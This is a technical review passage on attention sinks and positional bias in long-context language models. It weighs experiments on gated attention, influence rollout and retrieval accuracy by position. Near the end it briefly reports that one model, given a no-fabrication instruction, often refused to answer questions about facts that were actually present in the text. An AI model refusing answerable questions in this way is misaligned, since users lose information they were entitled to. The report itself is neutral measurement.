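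Massive activations may not always precede attention sinks. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) examined 50 prompts in Qwen3. The sink formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for the rest, but by the paper's strict criterion, activations jumped abruptly at layer 6 in both groups. In the ten early cases, heads were already attending to the first token before the jump. A broader measure of how the differences among all the token vectors are spread across directions helped predict sinks two to three layers ahead. Editing this distribution weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS, so its effect depends on the model.

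### Protection against over-mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that training favours attention sinks because they limit over-mixing, the repeated averaging that makes token vectors alike and can lead to representational collapse. A head that attends mostly to a token with a tiny value vector mixes almost no information between tokens.

The most direct experiment changes one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measures how far the change spreads through the vectors of Gemma 7B. Without the start-of-text marker, the change spreads much further and the heads' attention becomes more even.

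Training experiments provide better evidence. Models of about 120 million parameters were each trained on 5 billion tokens, and only the length of the training texts varied. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the training texts got longer. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads above the 80% threshold rises from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

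The Gemma experiment has a weakness: removing a marker that was always present in training can damage a model in other ways. In one of the paper's small models, trained with the marker fixed at the start, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model this damaged might spread any change further. A similar model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was about 2.7 with or without a marker.

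In Mistral 7B, removing the marker eliminated nearly all the sinks, but the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. This shows that a trained model can do without most of its sinks on short texts. However, Peng and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens, and over-mixing should do little harm at that length.

The results on text length and model size also fit the simpler explanation that heads use sinks whenever they have nothing useful to read. Rizwan and colleagues tested something close to this by training models of about a million parameters to retrieve a value from a 96-token text. Models that were also trained to predict every token of the text gave the first token 31.6% of their attention on average, compared with 4.9% for models scored only on the final answer.

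Rizwan and colleagues compare this with an even split of about 1%, but that figure applies only at the last position, because earlier positions have fewer tokens to attend to. Averaged over all positions, an even split gives the first token 4.4% of the weight, so the model trained only on the answer had essentially no sink. Text length and depth were the same in both cases, so over-mixing alone doesn't explain the difference. This model had only eight layers, however, so sinks could still reduce over-mixing in deep models with long inputs.

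### Attention lost to relevant text

*FocuSFT* argues that a sink that takes most of the attention makes models worse at learning from long texts. Its evidence is a single sample in which its fine-tuning method raised the content's share of attention from 13.5% to 41.4%. The first five tokens' share fell from 30.1% to 0.06%, so the content gained nearly as much as the sink lost.

FocuSFT changes two things about training. Before each update, it trains temporary extra weights for two steps on the same sample, so that the main weights are updated when the model already focuses better on the sample's content. It also lets tokens in the context attend to later context tokens as well as earlier ones. The first token is therefore no longer the only one that every position can attend to, which the paper says removes the sink. The table shows how each change affects accuracy on the long stories of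 BABILong.

| Training method | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 33.0% |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4% | 39.0% |
| Both | 84.4% | 42.8% |

The change that is supposed to remove the sink, when used alone, made the model slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from the temporary weights, which work without that change. The attention shares come from the two-way mask used in training, but the tests use the normal causal mask, so the sink may return when the model answers questions.

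The split of a head's output shows why a large sink need not hide relevant text. Like the constant in BlockSearch's denominator, a sink shrinks all the other weights by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Larger value or output matrices could make up for the smaller total. A head may still lose something if it gives the sink 80% of its weight at the position where it should fetch a fact. You can't tell how often this happens from an average over all heads and positions, because most heads have nothing to fetch at most positions.

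### A carrier of global information

Some researchers think a sink can also store information for later tokens, since so many heads read from it. The causal mask severely limits this for the first token, which can attend only to itself. If that token is the start-of-text marker, its keys and values are identical for every text. Even when Llama runs without the marker, the first word's vector ends up pointing in nearly the same direction for every text, which leaves little room for information about the word. Sinks at later positions can contain information about the text before them, but Peng and colleagues cite work that found such sinks mostly harmful.

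The weight on the marker can still be informative although its content never changes, as when a model counts a run of 1s.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the start marker attend to the whole prompt at one chosen layer while the model processes the prompt. The marker's vector then contains a summary that later layers and newly generated tokens can use. In tests on four models that take both images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with the same step-by-step prompting without the change, with standard deviations of about one point. The models also attended less to the marker and more to the content of the prompt.

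These gains are small but consistent across the four models. They are the best evidence for this view because they show that trained models can read a summary from the first position. This evidence doesn't extend to unmodified models, and the mask is a strong reason to think that they store nothing there. According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier method called OutRo also loosened the mask in this way, but its developers reported only marginal gains from that step alone on questions about video and sound.

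### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks to write less, they shouldn't need sinks once they have an easier way to do so. Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. When these numbers are near zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

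Qiu and colleagues tested several versions on a 15-billion-parameter model. Rizwan and colleagues collect the results:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Mean largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the output, with one gate value shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 |
| Independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 |

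Only the first of these gates, which controls whether each head writes at each position, nearly eliminated the sink. A gate on the values can suppress a token that is being read, but it can't depend on which position is reading, so the head still needs another way to turn off. The value gate reduced massive activations by 88% but left much of the sink in place, so large sinks don't require equally large activations.

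Gating also helped with longer texts. When Qiu and colleagues extended the models beyond their training length, the gated one scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one scored 31.7. Removing the sink may not explain the whole gain, because the gate also adds a nonlinear step and can suppress irrelevant content that a head has retrieved.

Peng and colleagues separated some of these effects, though only on short tasks. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. One version used gated attention, and another forced a sink by reserving a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. The table gives results for one of the three learning rates they tried. The last column is the plain average of the six scores they list (the paper's own averages are about two points higher, with similar differences between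 versions).

| Model | Heads with a sink | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1% | 50.0 |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 52.4 |
| Forced sink | 71.3% | 52.4 |

Removing the sink brought the same improvement as strengthening it. A reliable way for heads to write little seems to help, and a well-formed sink can be one. Peng and colleagues claim that higher sink rates consistently go with better performance, but the gated model is a counterexample. Another is a version they trained without the prediction loss at the marker, which scored 51.9, better than the standard model, with slightly fewer sinks.

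A learned constant in the softmax denominator should work much like a sink. If the first token's value vector is zero, the token affects the output only by adding $\exp(s_{i1})$ to the denominator, and a constant $e^b$ can replace that term. The constant doesn't depend on the query, but the head can adjust its other scores relative to it. In BlockSearch, adding such a constant barely improved accuracy, so the main problem there wasn't that heads had nowhere to put unneeded attention.

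Li and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a weight independently, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. This largely suppressed sinks during pretraining. They had the same success when they rescaled every head's output to a standard length so that the first position no longer stood out, even though this change gives heads no other place to put unneeded attention. Training also became faster.

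They take this as support for the variance account, but there is another possible explanation. After rescaling, attending to a short value vector no longer makes a head's output small, so a sink loses its main benefit. The experiment can't distinguish between a model that fails to form a sink and one that doesn't need one. It does suggest that models can train well even when heads can't easily make their output small.

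### Sinks and long-range retrieval

Rizwan and colleagues argue that removing sinks and reading a long text evenly are separate problems. They propose testing Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window that combines gated attention with layers that have fixed-size memory. The paper lists seven text lengths, from 4,000 to a million tokens, at which to measure the model's sinks and retrieval, and sets thresholds for judging the results, but it doesn't report any of these measurements. Its experiments use four models of about a million parameters, trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768.

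The comparison between the gated and the standard model is weak evidence for the claim. The sink received 26.1% of attention in the gated model and 31.6% in the standard model, but that difference is small compared with the variation across three training runs of the standard model, which ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so they could do little to replace the sink.

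According to the paper's text, the gated model had a smaller sink than the standard model but a stronger bias towards the end of a 768-token text. Its recall rose from about 22% for answers in the first tenth to 50% for those in the last. The paper's table, which divides the same text into quarters, suggests instead that the gated model's recall was more even than the standard model's. The gated model found 35.7% of answers in the first quarter and 35.9% in the last, while the standard model found 20.6% and 35.8%. With only 96 test texts per position, the curves are too noisy to show which account is right.

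The change of training objective supports the claim better. Computing the training loss only on the final answer removed the sink and hardly changed recall (33.3% compared with 32.0%), so the sink neither helped nor hurt retrieval here. But picking a value from the text at random would be right 25% of the time, so these models had barely learned to retrieve. The texts were also very short.

Larger models provide some indirect support. Most of FocuSFT's accuracy gain came from the part of its training that leaves the causal mask unchanged, and the constant in BlockSearch gave heads an outlet for unneeded attention but did not restore retrieval. Qiu and colleagues' RULER scores are the main evidence against this view. To test whether the missing sink caused the higher scores, one could run RULER on the version with gated values, which has small activations but still gives the first token 30%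 of its attention. If it did as well at 128,000 tokens as the version with almost no sink, the sink would be an unlikely cause of the standard model's failures.

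## Why is the middle of a text used less than its ends?

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that language models answered questions best when the relevant passage came first or last in the prompt, and much worse when it was in the middle. Their paper, *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, gave the effect its name. They gave each model a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. A typical version of the test uses 20 documents and puts the relevant one in position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. For GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model, accuracy plotted against position formed a U, with higher accuracy at the start (primacy bias) and at the end (recency bias). *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the 20-document test with current models and in several languages.

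Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can still do badly in the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine of them on school maths problems surrounded by filler. With 8,000 tokens and the problem in the middle, Kimi K2.5 solved 40%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and a Qwen model 4%. Stating the problem twice in the middle raised the first two to 92% and 70% but didn't help the Qwen model. When the second copy was at the end instead, all nine models scored within four points (at most two problems out of 50) of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. The length of the text and the filler therefore weren't the main obstacle at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models examined fell 10 and 12 points short even with the copy at the end.

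These comparisons cover only the middle and the end, so they don't show whether the start has an advantage too. They also measure something other than retrieving a fact, because a model may read a problem in the middle correctly but mistake it for part of the filler.

### Even attention through many layers

One explanation is that the transformer architecture favours the ends of a text even before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this bias from the causal mask and the residual path. In an untrained transformer, queries and keys are random, so attention scores are close to zero and each position attends about evenly to itself and all earlier positions, as assumed in the three-token rollout example.

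Let $x$ be a token's position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its influence density $\rho_H(x)$ is its share of the final vector after $H$ layers, divided by the average token's share. With one layer, the last position attends equally to all tokens, so the density is 1 everywhere.

With two layers and no residual path, a token's content can reach the end through any position $z$ between $x$ and 1. Position $z$ spreads its attention over the fraction $z$ of the text, so each token there gets a density of $1/z$. The last position then reads all these positions evenly:

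$$\rho_2(x) = \int_x^1 \frac{dz}{z} = \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

Each further layer adds another such integral, and the result is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Adding up the density over parts of the text gives these shares:

| Layers | First tenth of the text | Middle tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6% | 0.0005% |

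Early tokens have more influence because they have more routes to the end, as in rollout. With 24 layers, nearly all the influence comes from the first token. This is pure primacy, and the end of the text has less influence than the middle. Xinyi Wu and colleagues had proved in 2025 that attention without a residual path must collapse onto the first token as layers are added, but had not explained why real models don't.

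### What the residual path adds

Now give attention a share $\alpha$ of each layer's output and the residual path the remaining $1-\alpha$. A token's content then moves through attention in $r$ of the $H$ layers and stays where it is in the others. Summing over all values of $r$ gives

$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}$$

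The symbol $\delta(1-x)$ stands for a spike at the last token, whose content can stay in place through every layer.

Chowdhury describes the middle as a dead zone of order $1/(H-1)!$, which for 24 layers is about $4 \times 10^{-23}$. That figure applies only without the residual path. With it, tokens in the middle also benefit from routes that use attention just once or twice. How much the ends stand out then depends on $\alpha$. For 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the model gives individual tokens these shares:

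| $\alpha$ | First token | Token in the middle | Next-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Both ends have a clear advantage with $\alpha = 0.1$, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the last token has no advantage over one in the middle, so adding a residual path doesn't guarantee a U-shaped curve.

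The right side of this U is also only one token wide, as Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. The lowest point is right next to the last token. In the 2023 test, the question follows the documents, so the last token isn't part of the last document, and the formula alone can't explain why models do well on that document.

### Untrained and trained networks

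Chowdhury checked the derivation on a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, using 2,048 tokens of input. Chowdhury measured each token's influence by how strongly the sum of all output logits responds to a small change in the token's embedding (a gradient). Influence formed a U across positions, and the ranking of positions matched the formula's almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE hardly changed the ranking (again 0.99). This makes sense because random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them makes no difference on average. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use position vectors instead of RoPE, also produced a U.

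This is good evidence that a U-shaped influence curve needs neither training nor RoPE. The evidence that training fails to overcome the U shape is weaker. Averaged over 200 texts, the fully trained Qwen2's curve is also U-shaped, but its highest point is about 1,000 times its lowest, compared with about 100 times before training. Chowdhury takes this to mean that the model ends up using the easiest routes. But we would also expect the ratio to grow if training rewarded the model for relying on the ends, since the next word usually depends heavily on nearby text.

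Training also added features that the formula lacks. The raised part at the end widened to cover the last 10–15% of the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, spikes appeared at the boundaries in the trained model's curve but not in the untrained model's. In a separate run, the valley was already deepening during the first 100 training steps, but those steps cover only about 200,000 tokens.

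A weakness of the gradient measure is that it uses the sum of the logits, which changes when the same number is added to every logit, even though the next-token probabilities stay the same. This shouldn't affect the shape of the curve in an untrained network, but it could in a trained one.

The main gap is that the gradient measures a token's influence on the output but, as Chowdhury says, doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy. Like the over-squashing bound, the derivation ignores how a token's content affects the attention it gets. The measured curves are also averages over ordinary text, in which no particular passage matters, so a model could have little average sensitivity to the middle and still respond strongly when the answer is there.

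According to Chowdhury, Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues found in 2024 that attention weights were higher at the ends of the context than in the middle, regardless of content. When they subtracted this positional effect, models made much better use of the middle. The information there was evidently still available, but the attention heads were giving it too little weight.

### Measuring the share of attention

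How large $\alpha$ is in a trained model is something one can measure. Herasimchyk and colleagues did this separately for each layer and put the results into attention rollout, which normally gives attention and the residual path half each. If $x$ is the residual stream before attention and $o$ is what attention adds, the share of attention is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x+o\rVert + \lVert o\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+o\rVert}$$

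Suppose $x$ has length 10 and $o$ has length 2. If they are at right angles, their sum has length 10.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.11. If they point the same way, the sum has length 12 and $\lambda$ is 0.17. Both values of $\lambda$ are far below one half.

The experiment covered ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text, 30 combinations in all, using inputs of 256 tokens. The measure of influence was the gradient of the predicted token's probability, which avoids the problem with summed logits. The difference between a predicted profile and a measured one was the average distance the influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

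| Version of rollout | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Half attention, half residual path | 0.60 |
| Measured share in each layer | 0.09 |

This is the 85% reduction in error that the paper reports, but the rival methods are easy to beat. A rollout that puts all the influence on the first token has a distance equal to the average position of the measured influence, so that average must be around 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile's average position is 50% of the way through, so its distance could be as low as 0.12. The comparison would be more convincing if it included a flat profile.

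At 2,048 tokens, the adaptive version still did best for all ten models. For three of them, the fixed half was almost as good (0.15 against 0.14 for one version of BLOOM, an older open model).

How much of this comes from the architecture also depends on the model. Five of the ten models use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. For these, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention pattern, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. For the five RoPE models, they had to use average attention patterns from the trained models, including what the heads copy. The shares $\lambda$ come from trained models in both groups, so Chowdhury calls the case for an architectural prior partially circular.

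An intervention provides better evidence that the balance between attention and the residual path affects which positions have influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted the effect from earlier measurements. They expected weaker attention to shift influence from the first 26 tokens to the last 26, and stronger attention to do the reverse. All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, weakening attention lowered the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a prediction of 1.21. The experiment didn't test whether accuracy changed too.

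### A middle that wins

The mask and the residual path, even together, don't always produce a U-shaped pattern of influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the last token gives 98% of its attention to the second, and the second gives 99% to itself. If the shares $\lambda$ of all layers add up to 2, the first, second and third tokens get about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14 of the influence in the continuous version of their model. A head that has found a relevant passage in the middle of a document attends in much the same way.

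Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion by treating the layers as a continuous flow. The causal mask can amplify the influence of early positions. The residual path can preserve an advantage for recent positions, but only if the model's readout already favors them. They prove that the middle has less influence than either end under extra conditions on the size of these effects and how they interact, and they say that neither mechanism alone guarantees this U-shaped pattern for all weights and data.

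This is compatible with the measurements on untrained networks, because the U appears in the special case where attention is spread evenly and attention outputs are small, and random initialisation comes close to that case. Training can change both conditions, so the derivation describes a model at initialisation but doesn't determine how it behaves after training.

### Position bias layer by layer

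The curves so far describe whole networks. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position contributed at every layer of four trained models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. They used layer conductance, which applies integrated gradients to the vectors inside the model. They slid a ten-word window over a text so that the same words appeared at all ten positions and differences between words couldn't distort the comparison.

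In early layers, the last two positions accounted for about 30–40% of the total, compared with 20% for an even split. Their share rose with every layer until nearly all of the total was at the final position. In Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, the share of the first two positions peaked early at above 25% and then declined. In Phi-2, it stayed low in every layer. With windows of 50 words, the dip in the middle was clearer.

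The rise in recency shows that information gathers at the final position with depth. It doesn't show that the model relies less and less on early words, because the method credits the vector at a position, including whatever attention has already copied there from other positions. At the last layer, all the credit has to be at the final position. The rise is therefore consistent with rollout, in which the influence of early input tokens grows with depth.

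The profiles were almost identical for eight different texts and for one with its words in random order, with correlations above 0.99. This rules out the content of a particular text as the cause. It doesn't show whether the cause is architecture or training, because the weights that produce the profiles are learned. Phi-2 and Llama 3 are both causal transformers with RoPE, but their primacy differed, so these features alone don't determine the shape of the curve.

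Rahimi and colleagues also found that words such as "the" and "of" had a stronger recency bias than nouns and verbs, which kept more influence at the start of the window. If position alone explained the bias, every kind of word would have the same curve.

### Learning from two kinds of recall

In the rival account, models learn the curve from what their training requires them to retrieve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that some predictions need information from anywhere in the text and others need only the most recent part, and that a model trained on both will favour the ends. They tested this by training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns.

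- **Free recall.** The model has to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally.
- **Running span.** The model has to repeat only the last few words, between one and seven of them. The last word is part of every answer, and words further back than seventh from the end never are.
- **Both.** The model gives the recent words first and then the whole list.

Training on free recall alone produced nearly perfect accuracy at every position. The primacy effect was in the order of the answers, which tended to start with the first word and continue forwards. Training on running span produced a recency effect. After training on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models recalled the ends of the list better than the middle. Llama's accuracy remained almost perfect, but its answers now tended to start from either end.

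The order of recall is weak evidence for primacy. The correct answers were in random order during training, so the ideal prediction gives all 64 words an equal chance of coming first. Even a very slight preference for the start, whatever its cause, can then determine which word comes first.

A second task avoids this problem. The model sees a list of 64 symbols, then a few consecutive symbols from that list, and has to supply the ones that come next. Accuracy was close to perfect when the questions came evenly from the whole list or mostly from the end. With a mixture of the two, accuracy formed a pronounced U across the list for both GPT-2 models and a small one for Llama. The architecture and list length were the same in all three cases, so architecture alone can't explain why the U appeared only with the mixture.

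But the mixture is also harder. A model that gets nearly everything right on an easier task would show little bias in its scores, even if it had one. If the middle is the weakest part for architectural reasons, accuracy would drop there first as the task gets harder. Salvatore and colleagues don't measure how often real training text calls for recent or distant information, so their account of large language models rests on an analogy with these lists.

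Architecture may still contribute to primacy. A recurrent network, which reads left to right and keeps a running memory, also showed primacy in free recall. T5, whose encoder lets each token attend in both directions, started its answers from all parts of the list about equally often. This suggests that primacy requires reading in one direction, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

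### Switching off the sinks

Salvatore and colleagues also tested whether attention sinks support primacy. They applied dropout to whole attention layers in which a head gave the first token more than 80% of its attention weight on average. In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, most at the first word. On running span, the change wasn't significant. On the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost the U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama got worse only near the start. Disrupting attention to other positions lowered accuracy only locally.

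The intervention disables everything those layers compute, so it can't show what the sink itself does. Repeating 64 words probably needs more of the network than repeating seven. The work on StreamingLLM also showed that removing a sink can disrupt a trained model for reasons unrelated to memory. The small models that Rizwan and colleagues trained without a sink recalled about as much as those with one. Sinks may support primacy in the models tested here, but the experiment doesn't establish that they cause the U in general.

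### Recall among random tokens

If the curve came only from the structure of documents, it should disappear when the text has none. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave trained models prompts of random tokens. In one experiment, the same token appears several times, each time followed by different random tokens, and then once more at the end. An induction head should predict one of the tokens that followed the repeated token earlier, and the probabilities the model assigns to them show which occurrence most influences its prediction. Averaging over 5,000 prompts removes the effect of particular tokens.

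All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the repeated token, but they differed in which positions they favoured. Mistral 7B favoured late occurrences and Falcon-Mamba early ones. Gemma 2 9B favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many. The transformers among these models differ more than they should if the mask and the residual path determined the curve.

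The second experiment is closer to a retrieval task. The prompt contains five short episodes, with 200 random tokens between one episode and the next. Each episode has a cue, a token shared by all five, and a target. The prompt ends with one of the cues and the shared token, and the model should predict the matching target. Most models gave the right target the highest probability for most episodes. The paper's abstract says that retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle, but its results section mainly describes recency, with targets generally strongest near the end and weaker for earlier episodes in four of the models. This supports a disadvantage for the middle compared with the end, but it is weaker evidence for a full U shape, in which the start has an advantage too.

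Bajaj and colleagues then switched off up to 100 induction heads in each of the four transformers. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the average probability of the tokens that had followed the repeated token fell more than when they switched off random heads. Induction heads are therefore responsible for much of this recall. Showing that they also cause the position bias would require evidence that removing them changes the shape of the curve, not only its height.

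Recall also depended on position in three of the seven models that are state-space or recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba have no attention heads, so repeated averaging through attention can't explain their biases. These models still read in one direction and train on similar text, so the biases could come from limited memory or from the training data.

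### Observations that would separate the accounts

An architectural prior and a learned preference can coexist, but they make different predictions when only one of them changes.

| Experiment | If architecture sets the curve | If training demands set it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on questions drawn evenly from all positions, hard enough that errors remain | Errors concentrate in the middle | Errors spread evenly |
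| Train mostly on questions about the middle | The middle improves slowly and the ends stay strong | The middle becomes the best part |
| Shuffle passages in the training texts so that nearby ones are no more useful than distant ones | Recency remains | Recency between passages disappears |
| Change the balance of attention and residual path, with the same training data | Accuracy shifts between start and end | Accuracy keeps its shape |

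Salvatore and colleagues' setup could provide the first of these results fairly easily. Their models become nearly perfect on evenly distributed questions, but must have made mistakes earlier in training. Chowdhury argues that the training signal for the middle is weaker by the same factor as the middle's influence, so those positions should improve last. Measuring accuracy by position at early checkpoints would show whether they do.

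Herasimchyk and colleagues already have the intervention and a prediction for each model that the last experiment needs. They would have to repeat the intervention with a question and 20 documents, and record right and wrong answers instead of gradients. If weaker attention outputs moved influence towards the end but did not change the accuracy curve, the influence profile would be a poor explanation of the lost-in-the-middle effect.

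In the formula for even attention, more layers mean a stronger pull towards the start. But in Salvatore and colleagues' combined task, accuracy formed a U in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Large (36 layers), with almost no U in Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). Depth isn't the only factor, since the models also differ in size and position encoding. Training one design at several depths on the same lists would be a fairer test.

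## What changes as the input fills the window?

Early tests found the lost-in-the-middle effect in inputs of up to 6,000 tokens, but a later benchmark with inputs of about 100,000 tokens did not. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that the effect depends on how full the window is. An input of 6,000 tokens fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but about 5% of a 128,000-token one. They therefore measured relative input length, which is input length divided by window size.

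The researchers tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each of four datasets had 100 short passages, with one true-or-false question per passage to test retrieval and another to test reasoning. For example, one passage states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining the two statements. They put the passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of the window.

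Primacy here is accuracy at the start of the input minus accuracy in the middle, and recency is accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. When the input filled up to about half the window, both were positive on average, so accuracy was lowest in the middle. The dip was deepest when the input filled about 38% of the window for retrieval and 25% for reasoning. Recency rose until the window was half full and then levelled off, while primacy fell steeply past that point and became negative for retrieval. In a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on passages at the end, worse on those in the middle and worst on those at the start.

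Accuracy held up at the end, so it did not fall towards chance across the whole input. The same trends appeared when the researchers replaced the passages with Wikipedia pages about obscure facts and asked for a short answer instead of true or false.

All of this evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether attention heads stop finding the start of the text or later layers fail to use what the heads retrieve. Rahimi and colleagues add that both task difficulty and input length affect such scores, so the scores can't isolate how a model's layers weight each position.

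### Finding a fact and reasoning from it

Reasoning followed the same pattern as retrieval but was about ten percentage points less accurate. Veseli and colleagues argue that reasoning largely inherits its position bias from retrieval. To test this, they compared reasoning accuracy when the model answered the matching retrieval question correctly with its accuracy when it answered that question incorrectly.

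| Model | Reasoning accuracy after failed retrieval | After successful retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50% | 79% |

After successful retrieval, reasoning accuracy also depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all.

However, the design overstates the link because, in the paper's examples, the two questions in a pair always have the same right answer. Suppose a model can't find the passage and answers "false" to everything. It gets both questions right when the answer is "false" and both wrong when it is "true", so its retrieval and reasoning scores match even though it has retrieved nothing. Some results suggest a similar habit. On one dataset, Llama 3.3 answered only 15% of reasoning questions correctly after failed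 retrieval, when random guessing would get 50%. Pairs with independent answers would give a better estimate of the link.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that, in tests of five models on four tasks, longer inputs lowered accuracy even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the experimenters had removed every distraction.

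### Newer models in full windows

The best recent test that covers whole windows doesn't show a consistent shift. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) inserted invented facts into novels by Balzac and asked four commercial models from 2025 about them. It varied the text's length from 10% to 100% of each model's window and put the facts at ten depths. The table shows how often the models correctly reported a fact stated in the text.

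| Model | Window (tokens) | Average over all lengths | Full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% |

Two of the four models lost nothing in a full window, so a decline isn't inevitable, at least for facts this easy to look up. GPT-5 mini did decline. In a full window, it found all ten facts when most were near the two ends, and none when they clustered in the middle. Veseli and colleagues would predict that the start loses its advantage as the window fills, but then GPT-5 mini should have missed some of the facts there. This comparison rests on one prompt for each arrangement, so it is suggestive at best.

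Adding an instruction not to make anything up lowered GPT-5 mini's score with a full window from 89% to 72%. Once the input exceeded 60% of the window, the model often refused to answer questions about facts in the middle and later parts of the text. A curve of accuracy by position can therefore reflect how often a model refuses to answer as well as what it can find.

Other recent studies vary length or position but don't cover the whole window:

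- *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found that moving the relevant document among 20 changed accuracy in English by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 6.8 points. Twenty documents fill little of a large window, so this result says nothing about a nearly full one.
- *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) placed the relevant code at the start, middle or end of long programs. Most models did best with it at the end, particularly in COBOL, an old business programming language.
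- *Mixing Matters* (2026) reports an exploratory test with ten documents in which models of different architectures all favoured the end but differed in how well they used the start.
- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss of accuracy was 10.4 points, partly because models more often invented answers about things that weren't in the documents.

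The advantage of the end is the most consistent finding across these studies, while the advantage of the start varies much more between models.

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.556 to 0.302 at 40–50% of a 128,000-token window, which appears to confirm a threshold near half the window. But the researchers used texts at their natural lengths, so the longer texts may also have been harder. The window's size is also uncertain. Veseli and colleagues list a window of 32,000 tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. If the smaller model has the same window, its score fell well past the end of the window rather than halfway through it.

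### How often a model trains on each distance

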